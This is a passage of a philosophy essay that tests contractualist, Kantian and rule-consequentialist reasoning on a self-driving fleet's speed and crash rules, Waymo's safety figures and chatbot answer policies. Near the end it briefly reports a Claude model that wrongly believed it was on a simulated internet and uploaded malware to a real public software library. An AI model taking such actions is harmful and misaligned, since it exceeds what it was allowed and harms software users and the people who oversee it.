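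Francis gives a different argument against the ex post view, using three lotteries. Each has 100 million tickets, one of which kills its holder. In each case, we can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million people outside it from breaking a finger.

| Lottery | Who holds tickets | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 99 million people, one each | 99% |
| Unfair | Ted, 99 million | 99% |
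| Single-person | Bill, one | 1 in 100 million |

1. We must stop the Unfair lottery, since no number of broken fingers justifies leaving Ted almost certain to die.
2. An ex post contractualist treats the Fair lottery in the same way, because a death is just as likely. She must stop it too.
3. We needn't stop the Single-person lottery. People drive others to hospital with broken fingers, which puts pedestrians at a similar risk.
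4. But Bill's position is the same in the Fair lottery as in the Single-person one. He has one ticket. If his complaint isn't strong enough to make the fingers irrelevant when he is alone, it can't become strong enough because strangers have tickets too.

Otsuka might reply that the strong complaint in the Fair lottery belongs to whoever will die, a real person, although we can't yet say which one. Francis suggests lining up all 99 million people. Each faces a 1 in 100 million risk and none faces a 99% risk, so nobody in the line has that complaint.

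The same argument applies to the fleet. If the fast rule put one resident at a 1 in 100,000 risk and saved everyone else 6 hours a year, her complaint would be weak. On the ex post view, it becomes decisive once the rule endangers the rest of the town as well. Steuwer reaches a similar result by changing who decides. In this example, a pollutant will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. The chance of at least one death is about 63% for the whole state, but just over 1% for a county of 450,000 people. An ex post contractualist who discounts for the improbability of any death might forbid the state to release the chemical but allow every county to do so, although each resident is in the same position either way.

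Francis proposes keeping the ex ante measure of how strong a complaint is but never treating a small risk of death as too trivial to count against a certain death, so many small risks can add up. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 million New Yorkers will die, and 100 Texans are certain to die, we should save the New Yorkers, because that saves 800 people on average. This avoids the result about Ted, but only by adding up different people's complaints. Francis assumes from the start that we may do this when the harms are comparable, and a strict contractualist in Scanlon's original sense does not.

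### A person and a shape in the road

Zameska accepts the ban on aggregation but argues that one kind of ignorance does matter. The choice between firing the revolver at a person and destroying the opaque box has six equally likely possibilities. In one, the box is full, and either choice is justifiable because two people face the same harm and we can spare only one. In the other five, the box is empty, and only destroying it is justifiable. Only destroying the box is justifiable in all six, so Zameska concludes that we should destroy it.

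This distinction differs from Steuwer's. The cylinder has already stopped spinning, so whether the gun will fire is as settled as whether the box is full. The difference is that we know there is a person in front of the gun, even though we don't know what will happen to them, while the box may be empty. Zameska offers the argument to justify people's bias towards identified victims, but it supports that bias only when the unidentified victims may not exist. The residents of the fleet's town all exist. The operator doesn't know which of them will die, but each is in the same position as the person in front of the gun, so the argument gives her no reason to put a pedestrian in plain view ahead of the rest of the town.

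It applies more directly to what a vehicle's sensors detect. If a shape in the road has a one in six chance of being a person, and the only way to miss it is a manoeuvre with a one in six chance of killing the passenger, then on Zameska's argument the vehicle should hit the shape. That may be acceptable when at most one person could be there. But if the shape has a one in six chance of containing 100 people, Zameska's view still seems to require hitting it, which would kill about 17 people on average to avoid a one in six chance of killing one. Zameska attributes this to contractualism's refusal to aggregate and allows that others may see it as a reason to reject contractualism. Either way, a vehicle shouldn't treat a shape that might be a crowded bus stop like one that might be a single person.

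### Choosing not to look

If a rule is easier to justify while nobody knows whom it will harm, an operator has a reason not to find out. Frick discusses a vaccine that will fail some children whom a very expensive test could identify. He thinks doctors may give it without testing, and can tell each child that there are "justifiable limits on the resources" that other people can be expected to spend on finding out about her case. This justification depends on the cost of finding out, so it doesn't cover a free test, or a system whose designers deliberately keep it from learning whom its rule will harm.

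Suppose all the danger of the fast rule falls on the 10,000 residents of certain streets, and the operator could identify those streets by spending an afternoon on the records of last year's trips. She doesn't look, so as far as she knows, everybody faces a 1 in 100,000 risk and the fast rule is a good bet for each of them.

She can justify the speed on those terms, but not her choice to remain ignorant of which streets are dangerous. If a tenth of the driving happens on those streets, slowing down there would take 0.6 hours a year from each resident and prevent all ten deaths, which adds 3.5 hours of expected life for each person who doesn't know where the danger is. Everyone in the town therefore has reason to want her to find out. An ex ante contractualist can object to her ignorance without appealing to Steuwer's view. The same objection applies to an operator who leaves out pedestrian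 detectors so that its vehicles can't detect that they are about to hit somebody, since braking is only a small burden on the passengers.

The objection doesn't apply when identifying the carriers would make everyone's prospects worse. Say the doctors can produce either Vaccine 1 or Vaccine 3*, and a free test would reveal the 1,000 carriers. If they run the test, they can't justify Vaccine 3* to the carriers, so they have to give all the children Vaccine 1, with a value of 8. If they don't, they can give Vaccine 3*, with an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Every parent would vote against the test. On the ex ante view, it would be wrong for the doctors to run it, even though it is free.

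Steuwer thinks this kind of reasoning is self-deception. In his example, a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. She knows that one has disease x and the other has disease y, and that what helps one will harm the other, but she doesn't know who has which disease. Steuwer thinks she should treat this as a conflict between two people, rather than tell herself that their interests coincide because each has an even chance of either disease. By the same reasoning, the carriers have their full complaint whether or not the doctors run the test. He gives no weight to consent that people would give only because they lack information about themselves.

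His view gives less help with a self-driving ambulance. If it detects pedestrians and brakes for them, then by Kamm's numbers five patients die for each pedestrian it spares. Before anyone falls ill or steps into the road, every resident is better off if the city leaves the detector out. Steuwer can't object on behalf of doomed victims if chance still determines who will step out in front of the ambulance, and an ex post contractualist can point out that more people die if the ambulance brakes. So an engineer may apparently build an ambulance that can't detect pedestrians. But a contractualist who accepts the stronger objection to being killed would forbid her to build one that detects them and drives on, even though it would hit the same people and save the same patients.

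## Universal acceptance, actual compliance and rule consequentialism

Kant tests a maxim by imagining a world in which everyone acts on it, and Scanlon tests a principle by considering what life would be like if people generally accepted it. Neither condition holds for the fleet operator. She can make all her own vehicles drive as she likes, but they share the streets with human drivers who ignore the rules and with rival firms whose engineers may disagree with her. A rule that would be harmless if everyone followed it might kill people in a town where some don't.

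### The murderer at the door

The best-known case of this kind is the murderer in Kant's late essay on lying, who asks where to find the friend you are hiding. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, explains that for Kant you must answer truthfully if asked, even when only a bold lie might save your friend. Interpreters have called this "grotesque" and "morally perverse". If everyone did their duty, there would be no murderer and telling the truth would do no harm. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, sees a general difficulty. Kant sets a high ideal of conduct and tells us to live up to it whatever other people do, which seems to leave us powerless against evil.

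She thinks the universal law test permits the lie. On her practical reading of the test, most lies fail because they work only while most people tell the truth, but this one passes because the murderer hides his purpose.

1. Imagine that everyone lies to murderers to protect their victims, and that everyone knows this.
2. The murderer still supposes that you take him for an ordinary visitor.
3. He therefore expects an ordinary, honest answer, and he believes your lie.
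4. The lie works even in this world, so the maxim passes.

The argument fails if the murderer announces what he wants. Korsgaard thinks you should then refuse to answer, and may lie only if he forces you to answer.

*Kantian Maxims and Lying* objects that the argument needs the maxim "lie when you believe you are addressing a murderer", whereas the liar's real maxim is to lie when she is addressing one. The murderer knows what he is, so in a world where people always lied to murderers he would disbelieve you. As with the bank robber on Mill Street, the verdict depends on how we word the maxim. The argument also permits some less sympathetic lies. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey to find deserving people to give money to. If you see through him, the universal law test lets you lie to get the money. Korsgaard accepts this, but says you have no duty to tell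 that lie, whereas the duty to help others and your own self-respect both favour lying to the murderer.

The Formula of Humanity is stricter than the universal law test. It forbids every lie, because nobody can agree to a lie while being deceived by it. Korsgaard therefore proposes a theory with two levels, modelled on Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which assumes that everyone acts justly, and non-ideal theory, which doesn't. In her view, we should live by the Formula of Humanity in ordinary life. When that would make us tools of evil, the formula becomes a goal to work towards, and the universal law test limits what we may do in the meantime. Kant took a similar view of states. He hoped for lasting peace but drew up laws of war instead of telling countries to be pacifists.

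This is a good answer to the murderer, but it doesn't help the operator much. It lets her depart from the ideal when other people behave badly, as long as her maxim still passes the universal law test. The fast rule has already passed that test, and many worse rules for driving among careless people might pass it too.

### Rules that need everyone's cooperation

Rule consequentialism is the view that the right rules are those whose general acceptance would have the best results. Derek Parfit raised the ideal world objection against its simplest version, which evaluates a rule only by what would happen if everyone followed it. If everyone followed the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful. But some people are violent, and anyone who follows the rule among them can't defend herself or others.

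Adding an exception for self-defence doesn't help. Consider the rule "never use violence, unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can". If everyone follows it, nobody is ever violent first, so the second half never applies. The results are exactly as good as those of pacifism, so the simple version permits the massacre. *The ideal worlds objection* (Rumbold 2024) lists Kant's universal law test and Scanlon's contractualism among the theories this objection threatens.

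Rule consequentialists have responded by testing rules at levels of acceptance below 100%. Brad Hooker uses 90%. Holly Smith has considered judging each rule at whatever level suits it best. Michael Ridge takes the average over every level from 0% to 100%, and Parfit wanted rules that do best at every level. *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions* describes another option, which weights each level by its likelihood.

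Suppose the operator is deciding what her vehicles should do at junctions. Under a trusting rule, they cross at full speed whenever they have priority, relying on other drivers to give way. Nobody dies if all the other drivers do, but one person dies each year for every 1% who don't. Under a cautious rule, the vehicles slow down at every junction, and 8 people die each year however many drivers give way, because some drivers run into the slowing vehicles from behind. The operator knows that 95% of drivers in the town actually give way.

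| How to judge the rule | Deaths a year, trusting rule | Deaths a year, cautious rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody cooperates | 0 | 8 | Trusting |
| 90% cooperate | 10 | 8 | Cautious |
| Each rule at its best level | 0 | 8 | Trusting |
| Average over all levels | 50 | 8 | Cautious |
| Levels weighted by likelihood | 5 | 8 | Trusting |
| Best at every level | Varies | 8 | Neither |

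The trusting rule is safer in this town. Hooker's level and Ridge's average both favour the cautious rule because they take account of towns with worse drivers. The likelihood method reliably gives the right answer here because the operator knows the level in her own town, and the method amounts to predicting what will happen there.

Abelard Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018) argues that all these repairs miss the source of the problem, which is deciding what one person should do by looking at worlds she can't bring about, not imagining people who are too good. Podgorski imagines two devices. One will do an unimaginable amount of good if everybody follows the rule "do a jumping jack at noon every day". The other will destroy the universe if somebody does a jumping jack at noon while the rule lacks universal support. Since the rule would have wonderful results if everyone followed it,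 the simple version requires you to jump, even though you know that others won't and that your jump will destroy the universe.

Judging rules at a different level of acceptance doesn't solve the problem, because we can change the imagined device to match. If we judge rules at 90% acceptance, we can imagine a device that rewards 90% acceptance. If we average over levels of acceptance, the benefits of a device that rewards every level above 80% will outweigh a disaster at the actual level. We could avoid these results by also counting what happens when this person follows the rule in her exact circumstances, and letting that override everything else. But then any rule would do better with the added clause "except in these circumstances, where you should do whatever has the best results". With enough such clauses, rule consequentialism would require the same acts as act consequentialism.

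Podgorski extends the objection to Kant and Scanlon. If a maxim fails when its universal adoption would defeat its purpose, a device triggered by universal adoption could change the verdict on an act that will never trigger it. His fanciful devices illustrate the ordinary fact that a rule can have very different effects depending on how many people follow it.

Caleb Perl's *Solving the ideal worlds problem* responds by giving up imagined worlds and crediting rules with the good that actual conduct does. For example, the good done by fair trials counts in favour of a rule that calls fair trials right and framing the innocent wrong. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, argues that the question in his title suits cases of free-riding, and that moral theorists were wrong to generalise from them. His own maxim contractualism avoids distant worlds by considering only one agent's conduct,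 but that is also why Salein's litterers are a problem for him.

### The fleet and everyone else on the road

Podgorski's objection has much less force against a behaviour rule than against a rule for a million separate people. The operator can make every vehicle in her fleet follow the fast rule immediately. The ten deaths a year are a forecast, and she doesn't have to ask what would happen if only 80% of her vehicles accepted the rule. Human beings can also accept a rule without acting on it, an objection Nebel (2012) presses against Parfit's kind of rule consequentialism, but software that applies a speed setting has no such gap between acceptance and compliance. Podgorski allows that we may judge an institution or a collective pattern of behaviour by comparing whole patterns, as long as we don't conclude that each person may act on the best one.

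This answers the objection only for the operator's own vehicles. She can't ensure that human drivers always give way, and the trusting rule could be disastrous if she moved the fleet to a town where only half of them do. She has to know which drivers fail to give way as well as how many. Podgorski notes that a rule telling the richest tenth of people to give away half their income works very differently if the 10% who reject it are the richest. Similarly, if one driver in twenty ignores priority, the danger is greater when all of those drivers pass the same school.

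Rival firms create a harder problem. Suppose the operator chooses the slow rule, and residents respond by switching 6 million of their 10 million trips to a competitor whose vehicles kill two people per million trips. Twelve people then die each year, compared with ten if she had chosen the fast rule and kept her customers. The slow rule would save everyone if both firms adopted it, but it increases deaths if she adopts it alone.

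A Kantian can reply that the competitor kills those twelve people. Korsgaard counts it as an advantage of Kant's theory that it gives each person a limited sphere of responsibility, though she thinks it would be grotesque to stay inside it in cases like the murderer's. The operator should also be wary of the argument for the fast rule, because her competitor could use it too, and each firm would then drive fast because the other did. Imagining universal acceptance helps both firms see what they could have together, but it doesn't settle what the operator should do while the competitor refuses, except perhaps to press the town for a speed limit that binds them both.

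### Parfit's route to rule consequentialism

Even if everybody complied, judging rules by universal acceptance might not give Kantians the alternative to consequentialism that they want. Parfit thought that Kant should have asked what everyone could will, and not only what the agent could. This revision is attractive because an operator who lives on a safe street can no longer decide the matter for people on dangerous ones. Setiya's *Wrong-making Reasons* gives Parfit's Kantian Contractualist Formula as "Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will."

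In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues from this formula to rule consequentialism. In outline:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit calls them optimific.
4. Everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to choose the optimific principles.
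5. Nobody has other reasons, such as concern for herself, that decisively outweigh these.
6. So everyone has sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles.
7. There are no significantly different principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
8. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Parfit needs to claim only that it wouldn't be irrational for a resident of the dangerous streets to put the town's good before her own life, not that she must. This seems right if her death would save several strangers, since people who make such sacrifices aren't irrational. It is much less convincing if the others would only get home sooner.

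Otsuka (2009), in *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, defends constraints against Parfit's argument. He disputes Parfit's claim that people choosing principles would lack decisive reasons to choose ones that prohibit harming others. If they have such reasons, not everybody could rationally choose the optimific principles, and the argument fails at its fifth step.

Parfit then tries to include Scanlon's contractualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that if there is only one relevant principle that everyone could rationally choose, nobody's objection to it can be as strong as the strongest objection to each alternative, so nobody could reasonably reject it. The three theories would then agree that an act is wrong when it breaks a principle that is optimific, that is the only one everyone could rationally choose, and that nobody could reasonably reject.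 Parfit compared the theories' defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

*Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?* argues that Parfit misrepresents Kant's aims. Ridge, in *Climb every mountain?*, thinks Parfit's argument fails partly because Parfit misunderstands how rightness depends on different levels of acceptance, though he suggests that averaging over those levels might rescue some of it. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit’s ‘Triple Theory’ and its Troubles*, grant that agreement between independent theories would be some evidence for them, but argue that the more Parfit changes the theories, the less their agreement proves, because "of course they agree if they've been modified to do so". Scanlon made a related point about the Kantian half of the argument, that how surprised we should be depends on how close Parfit's theories are to Kant's.

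### Who may object, and on what grounds

The version of contractualism in Parfit's argument leaves out two restrictions that Scanlon placed on objections. Under the Individualist Restriction, a person may object to a principle only because of what it means for herself or for some other single person. Under the Impersonalist Restriction, nobody may object that a principle makes the world worse apart from its effects on particular people. Together they rule out objections based on the town's 6 million hours, because residents can't add their hours together and nobody can argue that a world with more free time is better.

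Without the restrictions, the theory is much closer to rule consequentialism. If the optimific principle gives small benefits to many people at one person's expense, that person can still object to it. But the others can now object to her alternative because it makes things go worse overall, and Parfit thinks she can't reasonably reject the optimific principle given that objection.

Scanlon thinks that some states of the world are better than others, and that we have reason, for instance, to prevent the pain of animals. He excludes such reasons from contractualism because it concerns only what people owe to one another. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit replies with the example of a policy that makes our lives slightly easier but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century from now. The choice of policy affects who is born, so the people living then would never have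 existed without this one, and their lives are still worth living. None of them can complain that the policy made them worse off, yet it seems wrong. The objection that it makes the world go worse would explain why.

His argument against the Individualist Restriction uses a doctor's choice between two treatments. Jack and many other people are 25, and without treatment all of them will die at 30.

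- One lets Jack live to 70, while everybody else still dies at 30.
- The other lets Jack and everybody else live to 35.

If we compare people one at a time, Jack would lose 35 years under the second treatment, while each of the others would lose only 5 under the first. The restriction therefore tells the doctor to give Jack his 40 extra years, even if there are a million others. Parfit calls this "clearly false". He would choose the second treatment even with only seven others, when it would give eight people 5 years each and so add the same total of 40 years.

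Parfit contrasts this with a case in which, without help, Jack would die at 30 and twenty others would die at 70. In that case, it is fairly plausible to give Jack 40 more years rather than give each of the others 5 more, because Jack is so much worse off. Parfit concludes that utilitarians rightly count numbers but wrongly ignore how benefits are distributed. He would let many people combine their objections, while giving more weight to the claims of whoever is worse off.

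I find the doctor's choice convincing. Scanlon's later view, on which a single stranger must take account of the reasons of five others, doesn't clearly help justify it, because that argument concerns people with equally strong reasons. But dropping the restriction for Jack's case doesn't commit us to adding up minutes. Parfit's others would die young without help, and he stresses that each would gain a significant amount. The fleet's passengers face no such threat, and each would gain 6 hours a year. A contractualist could accept that the others' combined claims outweigh Jack's and still deny that the passengers' combined claims outweigh those of the people killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that defenders of the restriction could keep it and say that Parfit's reactions to such cases are those of a consequentialist.

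### Ten deaths and 6 million hours

A simple rule consequentialist judges the fast rule as a cost-benefit analyst does, by comparing the 3.5 million hours of life lost under it with the 6 million hours of travel it saves. She therefore agrees with the ex ante view about the original fast rule, as we would expect from Fried's criticism.

The two views still give different reasons. A rule consequentialist tells a victim's family that the town gained more than it lost, while an ex ante contractualist tells them that the rule was a good bet for the victim too. The contractualist can't say this when the risks or benefits are unequal, and then the two views reach different verdicts.

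| Choice | Adding up the results | Ex ante contractualism |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow, everyone at equal risk | Fast, since 6 million hours outweigh 3.5 million | Fast, since each resident gains 2.5 hours |
| Fast or slow, all the danger on the known streets | Fast, since the totals are the same | Slow, since each resident there loses 344 hours |
| Fast or slow, a tenth of residents never ride | Fast, since 5.4 million hours outweigh 3.5 million | Slow, since non-riders lose 3.5 hours each and riders gain only 2.5 |
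| Ten deaths on the known streets or 400 across the town | Ten deaths | 400 deaths |

The number of non-riders matters to the rule consequentialist. If fewer than about 583,000 residents used the fleet, the time saved would no longer make up for the deaths, and she would choose the slow rule. For the ex ante contractualist, a non-rider's complaint is just as strong whether he is one of 400,000 or the only one in town.

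A rule consequentialist can also care about distribution, which may make her stricter than the ex ante view. Suppose she gives extra weight to losses that leave people very badly off, such as dying with 40 years of life left. If she counts each hour lost to such a death as 1.8 hours, the ten deaths count as 6.3 million hours, and she rejects the fast rule. The ex ante contractualist has no similar reason to reject it, because all the residents have the same prospects before anyone dies.

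The usual advantage of rule consequentialism over act consequentialism largely disappears for a fleet of vehicles. Perl illustrates the advantage with a sheriff who could save five people from a lynch mob by framing an innocent man. One sheriff who does this without being caught doesn't destroy trust in the courts, so an act consequentialist may have to approve. A rule consequentialist can forbid it because everybody would be worse off if sheriffs generally did this. But a fleet operator's single choice sets the conduct of every vehicle she runs. If the rule she chooses would destroy the town's trust in the fleet, that is a bad result of her choice, and both act and rule consequentialists will count it.

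They both have difficulty with rules like the one in Kamm's example, which forbids ambulances to brake for a pedestrian in plain view and saves more people than it kills. A consequentialist can object that the rule would make people afraid to cross the road, which is bad for everyone. But people get used to dangers, as they have to ordinary traffic. If the fear faded, the consequentialist would have to approve of the rule, while a contractualist could still object on behalf of the pedestrian.

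## Rules for self-driving cars and chatbots judged by these tests

In the fleet case, the operator knows how many people each speed will kill. People who write rules for real vehicles and chatbots know much less, and few of them start from Kant or Scanlon. Some still reach arguments a contractualist would recognise, usually after noticing that one decision would govern many cases.

### Crash rules and everyone's interest beforehand

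An ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. Under the ninth, which covers unavoidable accidents, programmers may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and they may not set victims off against one another. But the commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

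These points seem inconsistent because a program that reduces injuries will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid two. The commission reasoned that nobody knows before an accident who will be in the way, so a program that lowers everybody's risk equally is in everybody's interest, including that of the person it eventually kills. It compared this with vaccination, but refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one particular person to save several others.

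The first half of this is very close to ex ante contractualism, and the second resembles Frick's requirement that people justify every stage of an activity. The commission reasoned from the German constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which owes something to Kant, but it used neither the universal law test nor Scanlon's test. Its position is also difficult to apply, because software has to carry out the general program in particular accidents. Suppose a vehicle detects one person on its left and two on its right. If the program applies, it offsets one victim against two. If it doesn't, the program seems to apply only when the vehicle can't yet tell who is where.

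In 2015, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin defended the argument from each person's interests before any accident happens. If cars always steer towards the smaller group, fewer people die, and each person's risk falls as long as she is equally likely to be in either group. Like Frick's argument about giving each child the riskier vaccine, this one fails when people's prospects differ.

Suppose the town has 12 unavoidable collisions a year. In each one, a car must hit either one person or two. The car could always spare the two, or it could toss a coin.

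| | Always spare the pair | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 12 | 18 |
| Yearly risk, if anybody may be in either position | 12 in 1 million | 18 in 1 million |
| Yearly risk to cyclists, if the lone person is always one of 100,000 cyclists | 120 in 1 million | 60 in 1 million |
| Yearly risk to everybody else in that case | 0 | About 13 in 1 million |

If the lone person is always a cyclist, each cyclist loses 21 hours of expected life a year when the car spares the pair rather than tossing a coin. With the coin, everybody else loses less than 5 hours each. The cyclists have the stronger complaint, so the ex ante view favours the coin, even though tossing it kills six more people. Sparing the pair also fails the commission's condition that the program must lower everybody's risk equally.

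Frances Kamm's ambulance cases suggest that the rule may be hard to justify to the person in the car's path even when the risks are equal. Her chapter *The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem* (2020) considers self-driving cars alongside medical treatments and the distribution of harm.

Derek Leben proposed a different rule in 2017, based on Rawls's veil of ignorance. His algorithm estimates each person's chance of surviving under each manoeuvre the car could make. It then compares the lowest chance under each manoeuvre and selects the manoeuvre where that chance is highest. Leben argues that people behind the veil would agree to this rule.

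Geoff Keeling objected that this gives too much weight to whoever is worst off. In an exaggerated example, if the car swerves left, a cyclist has a 10% chance of surviving and twenty people at a bus stop are safe. If it swerves right, each of the twenty-one has an 11% chance. Leben's algorithm sends the car right because 11% is better than 10%, even though this will kill about 19 people on average.

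A contractualist who compares complaints doesn't have to accept this result. Swerving left instead of right lowers the cyclist's chance of survival by one percentage point, while swerving right instead of left lowers it by 89 points for each person at the bus stop. Each of them therefore has a much stronger complaint than the cyclist. Leben's rule depends only on how badly off the worst-placed person would be, not on how much each person loses.

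### What one robotaxi company measures

The German commission also held that regulators should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The largest published record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's latest analysis covers over 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. Its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes that injured somebody (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse.

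Waymo compares its crashes with the number it calculates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates, based on an average human crash rate. It counts its own crashes whoever was at fault. The human benchmarks are for surface streets, according to Waymo's account of its method.

If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and the robotaxis had about 185. Serious crashes are much rarer. In the company's figures to March 2026, the reduction was 94%, or 47 crashes, so human drivers would have had about 50 and the robotaxis had about three. Three crashes are too few to estimate the long-run rate precisely, though even nine would have been an 82% reduction.

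These figures come from the company, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. It also mentions analysts' caution that the vehicles travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries here, and separate figures for deaths wouldn't yet show much. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers might have killed about three people over the same distance. (The invented fleet is far more dangerous. If its trips averaged ten miles, it would kill ten people per 100 million miles.)

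How far this justifies the robotaxis depends on what we compare them with. If the alternative is human drivers, even an ex post contractualist can approve. People injured by robotaxis can object to their whole loss, but so could the larger number whom human drivers would have injured, and Scanlon's later view lets numbers matter when the losses are similar. A resident who objects to a principle can also compare it with every other available alternative, including the same robotaxis at a lower speed. Being safer than the average driver doesn't justify the higher speed.

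The ex ante view also requires figures for each group of people. Quartz reports a 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, which is encouraging. But a pedestrian who never rides in robotaxis benefits only if they replace other cars, and some robotaxi trips replace bus journeys or walks, which puts an extra car on the road. With an 82% reduction, injuries fall overall if more than 18% of robotaxi miles replace miles that people would have driven themselves. That seems very likely in the town as a whole, though it might not hold on every street.

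### A thousand people sending the same message

A chatbot rarely hurts anybody directly and is more likely to give an answer to somebody who then does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions send Claude similar messages.

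They suggest imagining that 1,000 users have asked which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. A few may intend harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe. The information is easy to find and useful to know, so it is probably fine to tell people what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making such gases. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to cause harm. It may carry out other tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

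Askell and colleagues add that thinking about policies helps when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Scanlon's principles have the same advantage over judging each act separately.

The passage has probably not changed since January 2026. A June copy of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has the same discussion of costs and benefits, apart from small wording corrections. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), a September report on a panel at Harvard, treats the January document as current.

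Askell and colleagues use neither Kant's test nor Scanlon's. They care more about good conduct in particular situations than about ethical theory, and they generally prefer judgment to strict rules. They include a few hard constraints that no argument should override, such as a ban on helping to create biological weapons. For everything else, imagining a policy is one step in judging a particular message. Nobody at Anthropic writes a rule for each question, so the chatbot's behaviour rule, in the sense that applies to the fleet, is whatever answer it tends to give to that kind of message.

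A chatbot is less predictable than a vehicle with a speed setting. At the Harvard panel, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, conceded that Claude doesn't always follow the constitution. In one case, a Claude model wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. Apart from vehicle faults, a speed rule causes only the harm its designers chose. Anyone testing a chatbot's rule also has to consider how often the chatbot will break it.

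### One killer among a million askers

Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 10 million ask a chatbot the same question each year. One asker in a million uses the answer to kill somebody they could not have killed without it. Each victim had never used the chatbot and would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The answer saves every other asker 15 minutes of searching.

The number of users a person imagines affects whether they imagine a victim. Among 1,000 askers, the chance of at least one killer is about 0.1%, so a person who imagines only 1,000 will probably not imagine a victim. The chance is about 63% among 1 million askers and about 99.995% among 10 million, the same as for the fleet. The chatbot will contribute to about ten deaths a year.

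An ex ante contractualist starts with each person's prospects. If the victims could be anybody, each resident has a 1 in 10 million risk of dying this way in a year, which shortens their expected life by 2.1 minutes.

350,000 hours × 1/10,000,000 = 0.035 hours ≈ 2.1 minutes

If the chatbot answers, someone who never asks loses 2.1 minutes of expected life. If it refuses, someone who asks loses 15 minutes but gains 2.1 minutes of expected life, a net loss of 12.9 minutes. The asker's complaint is stronger, so the chatbot may answer.

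A cost-benefit analyst disagrees, because the answers save 2.5 million hours in total but the ten deaths take away 3.5 million. She would allow the chatbot to answer only if each answer saved more than 21 minutes, whereas the ex ante contractualist requires only more than 4.2 minutes. The contractualist therefore protects the few victims less than she does, the opposite of what contractualists usually hope for, because the benefit goes to 10 million people and the risk is spread over 100 million. If the same ten victims came from a population ten times as large, each person's complaint would be ten times weaker.

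The assumption that the victims could be anybody is doubtful, though. Someone who sets out to poison another person usually has a particular person in mind. If all ten victims came from a group of 50,000 people who live with a violent partner, each member of the group would face a 1 in 5,000 risk and lose 70 hours of expected life. The ex ante view would then forbid the answer, as it forbids concentrating the fleet's danger on certain streets. The company couldn't name these people, but it could know that the group exists.

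On Steuwer's version of contractualism, the victim's position is even stronger. When a killer asks a chatbot for help poisoning someone, his intended victim is already a particular person. If he has made up his mind and needs only the answer, she has no chance of escaping once he gets it, so she has a doomed person's complaint even though nobody at the company knows she exists. A pedestrian who may or may not step in front of a self-driving car next year does not yet have that complaint.

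An ex post contractualist forbids giving the answer whoever the victims are, because each victim loses 350,000 hours and nobody else loses more than 15 minutes. She can reconsider if refusing would also lead to deaths. If warnings about household chemicals prevented 30 accidental deaths a year, people on both sides could die, and she could favour the larger group. The constitution's example is easiest to defend in this way, because people who ask in order to stay safe may have as much at stake as the victims.

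It also matters whether the killers could find the information elsewhere. If nine in ten would have found it anyway, the chatbot's answers add only one death a year. The other nine victims would have died regardless, so the chatbot's policy does not make them worse off. This reverses the cost-benefit analyst's verdict, because the one added death loses 350,000 hours and the answers still save 2.5 million. The ex post view still forbids the answers for the sake of the one remaining victim.

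### What a Kantian would ask

A Kantian has to say whose maxim is being tested. If it is the company's, the maxim might be: "When people ask which household chemicals are dangerous together, I will have my chatbot tell them, in order to keep them informed, although I know that about one in a million will use the answer to kill." Like the operator's known-deaths maxim, this passes the universal law test, because curious and careful people would still get their answers if every company did the same.

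The proportion of killers hardly affects whether the maxim passes the test. It would pass just as easily if they were one in a thousand, because the company would still achieve its purpose. For Askell and colleagues, though, the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million can matter a great deal, depending on how bad the harm is.

A killer using a chatbot resembles the murderer at the door, except that the chatbot can't tell him from the other 999,999 people. Here Claude's constitution is closer to Kant than to Korsgaard. Askell and colleagues want Claude basically never to lie, even in small ways that most people would allow. Claude may refuse to answer without giving its reasons, but it should be open about refusing, and it shouldn't give a deliberately bad answer while implying that it has done its best. Under this policy, Claude could refuse to tell the murderer where his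 intended victim is, but it shouldn't give him a false address.

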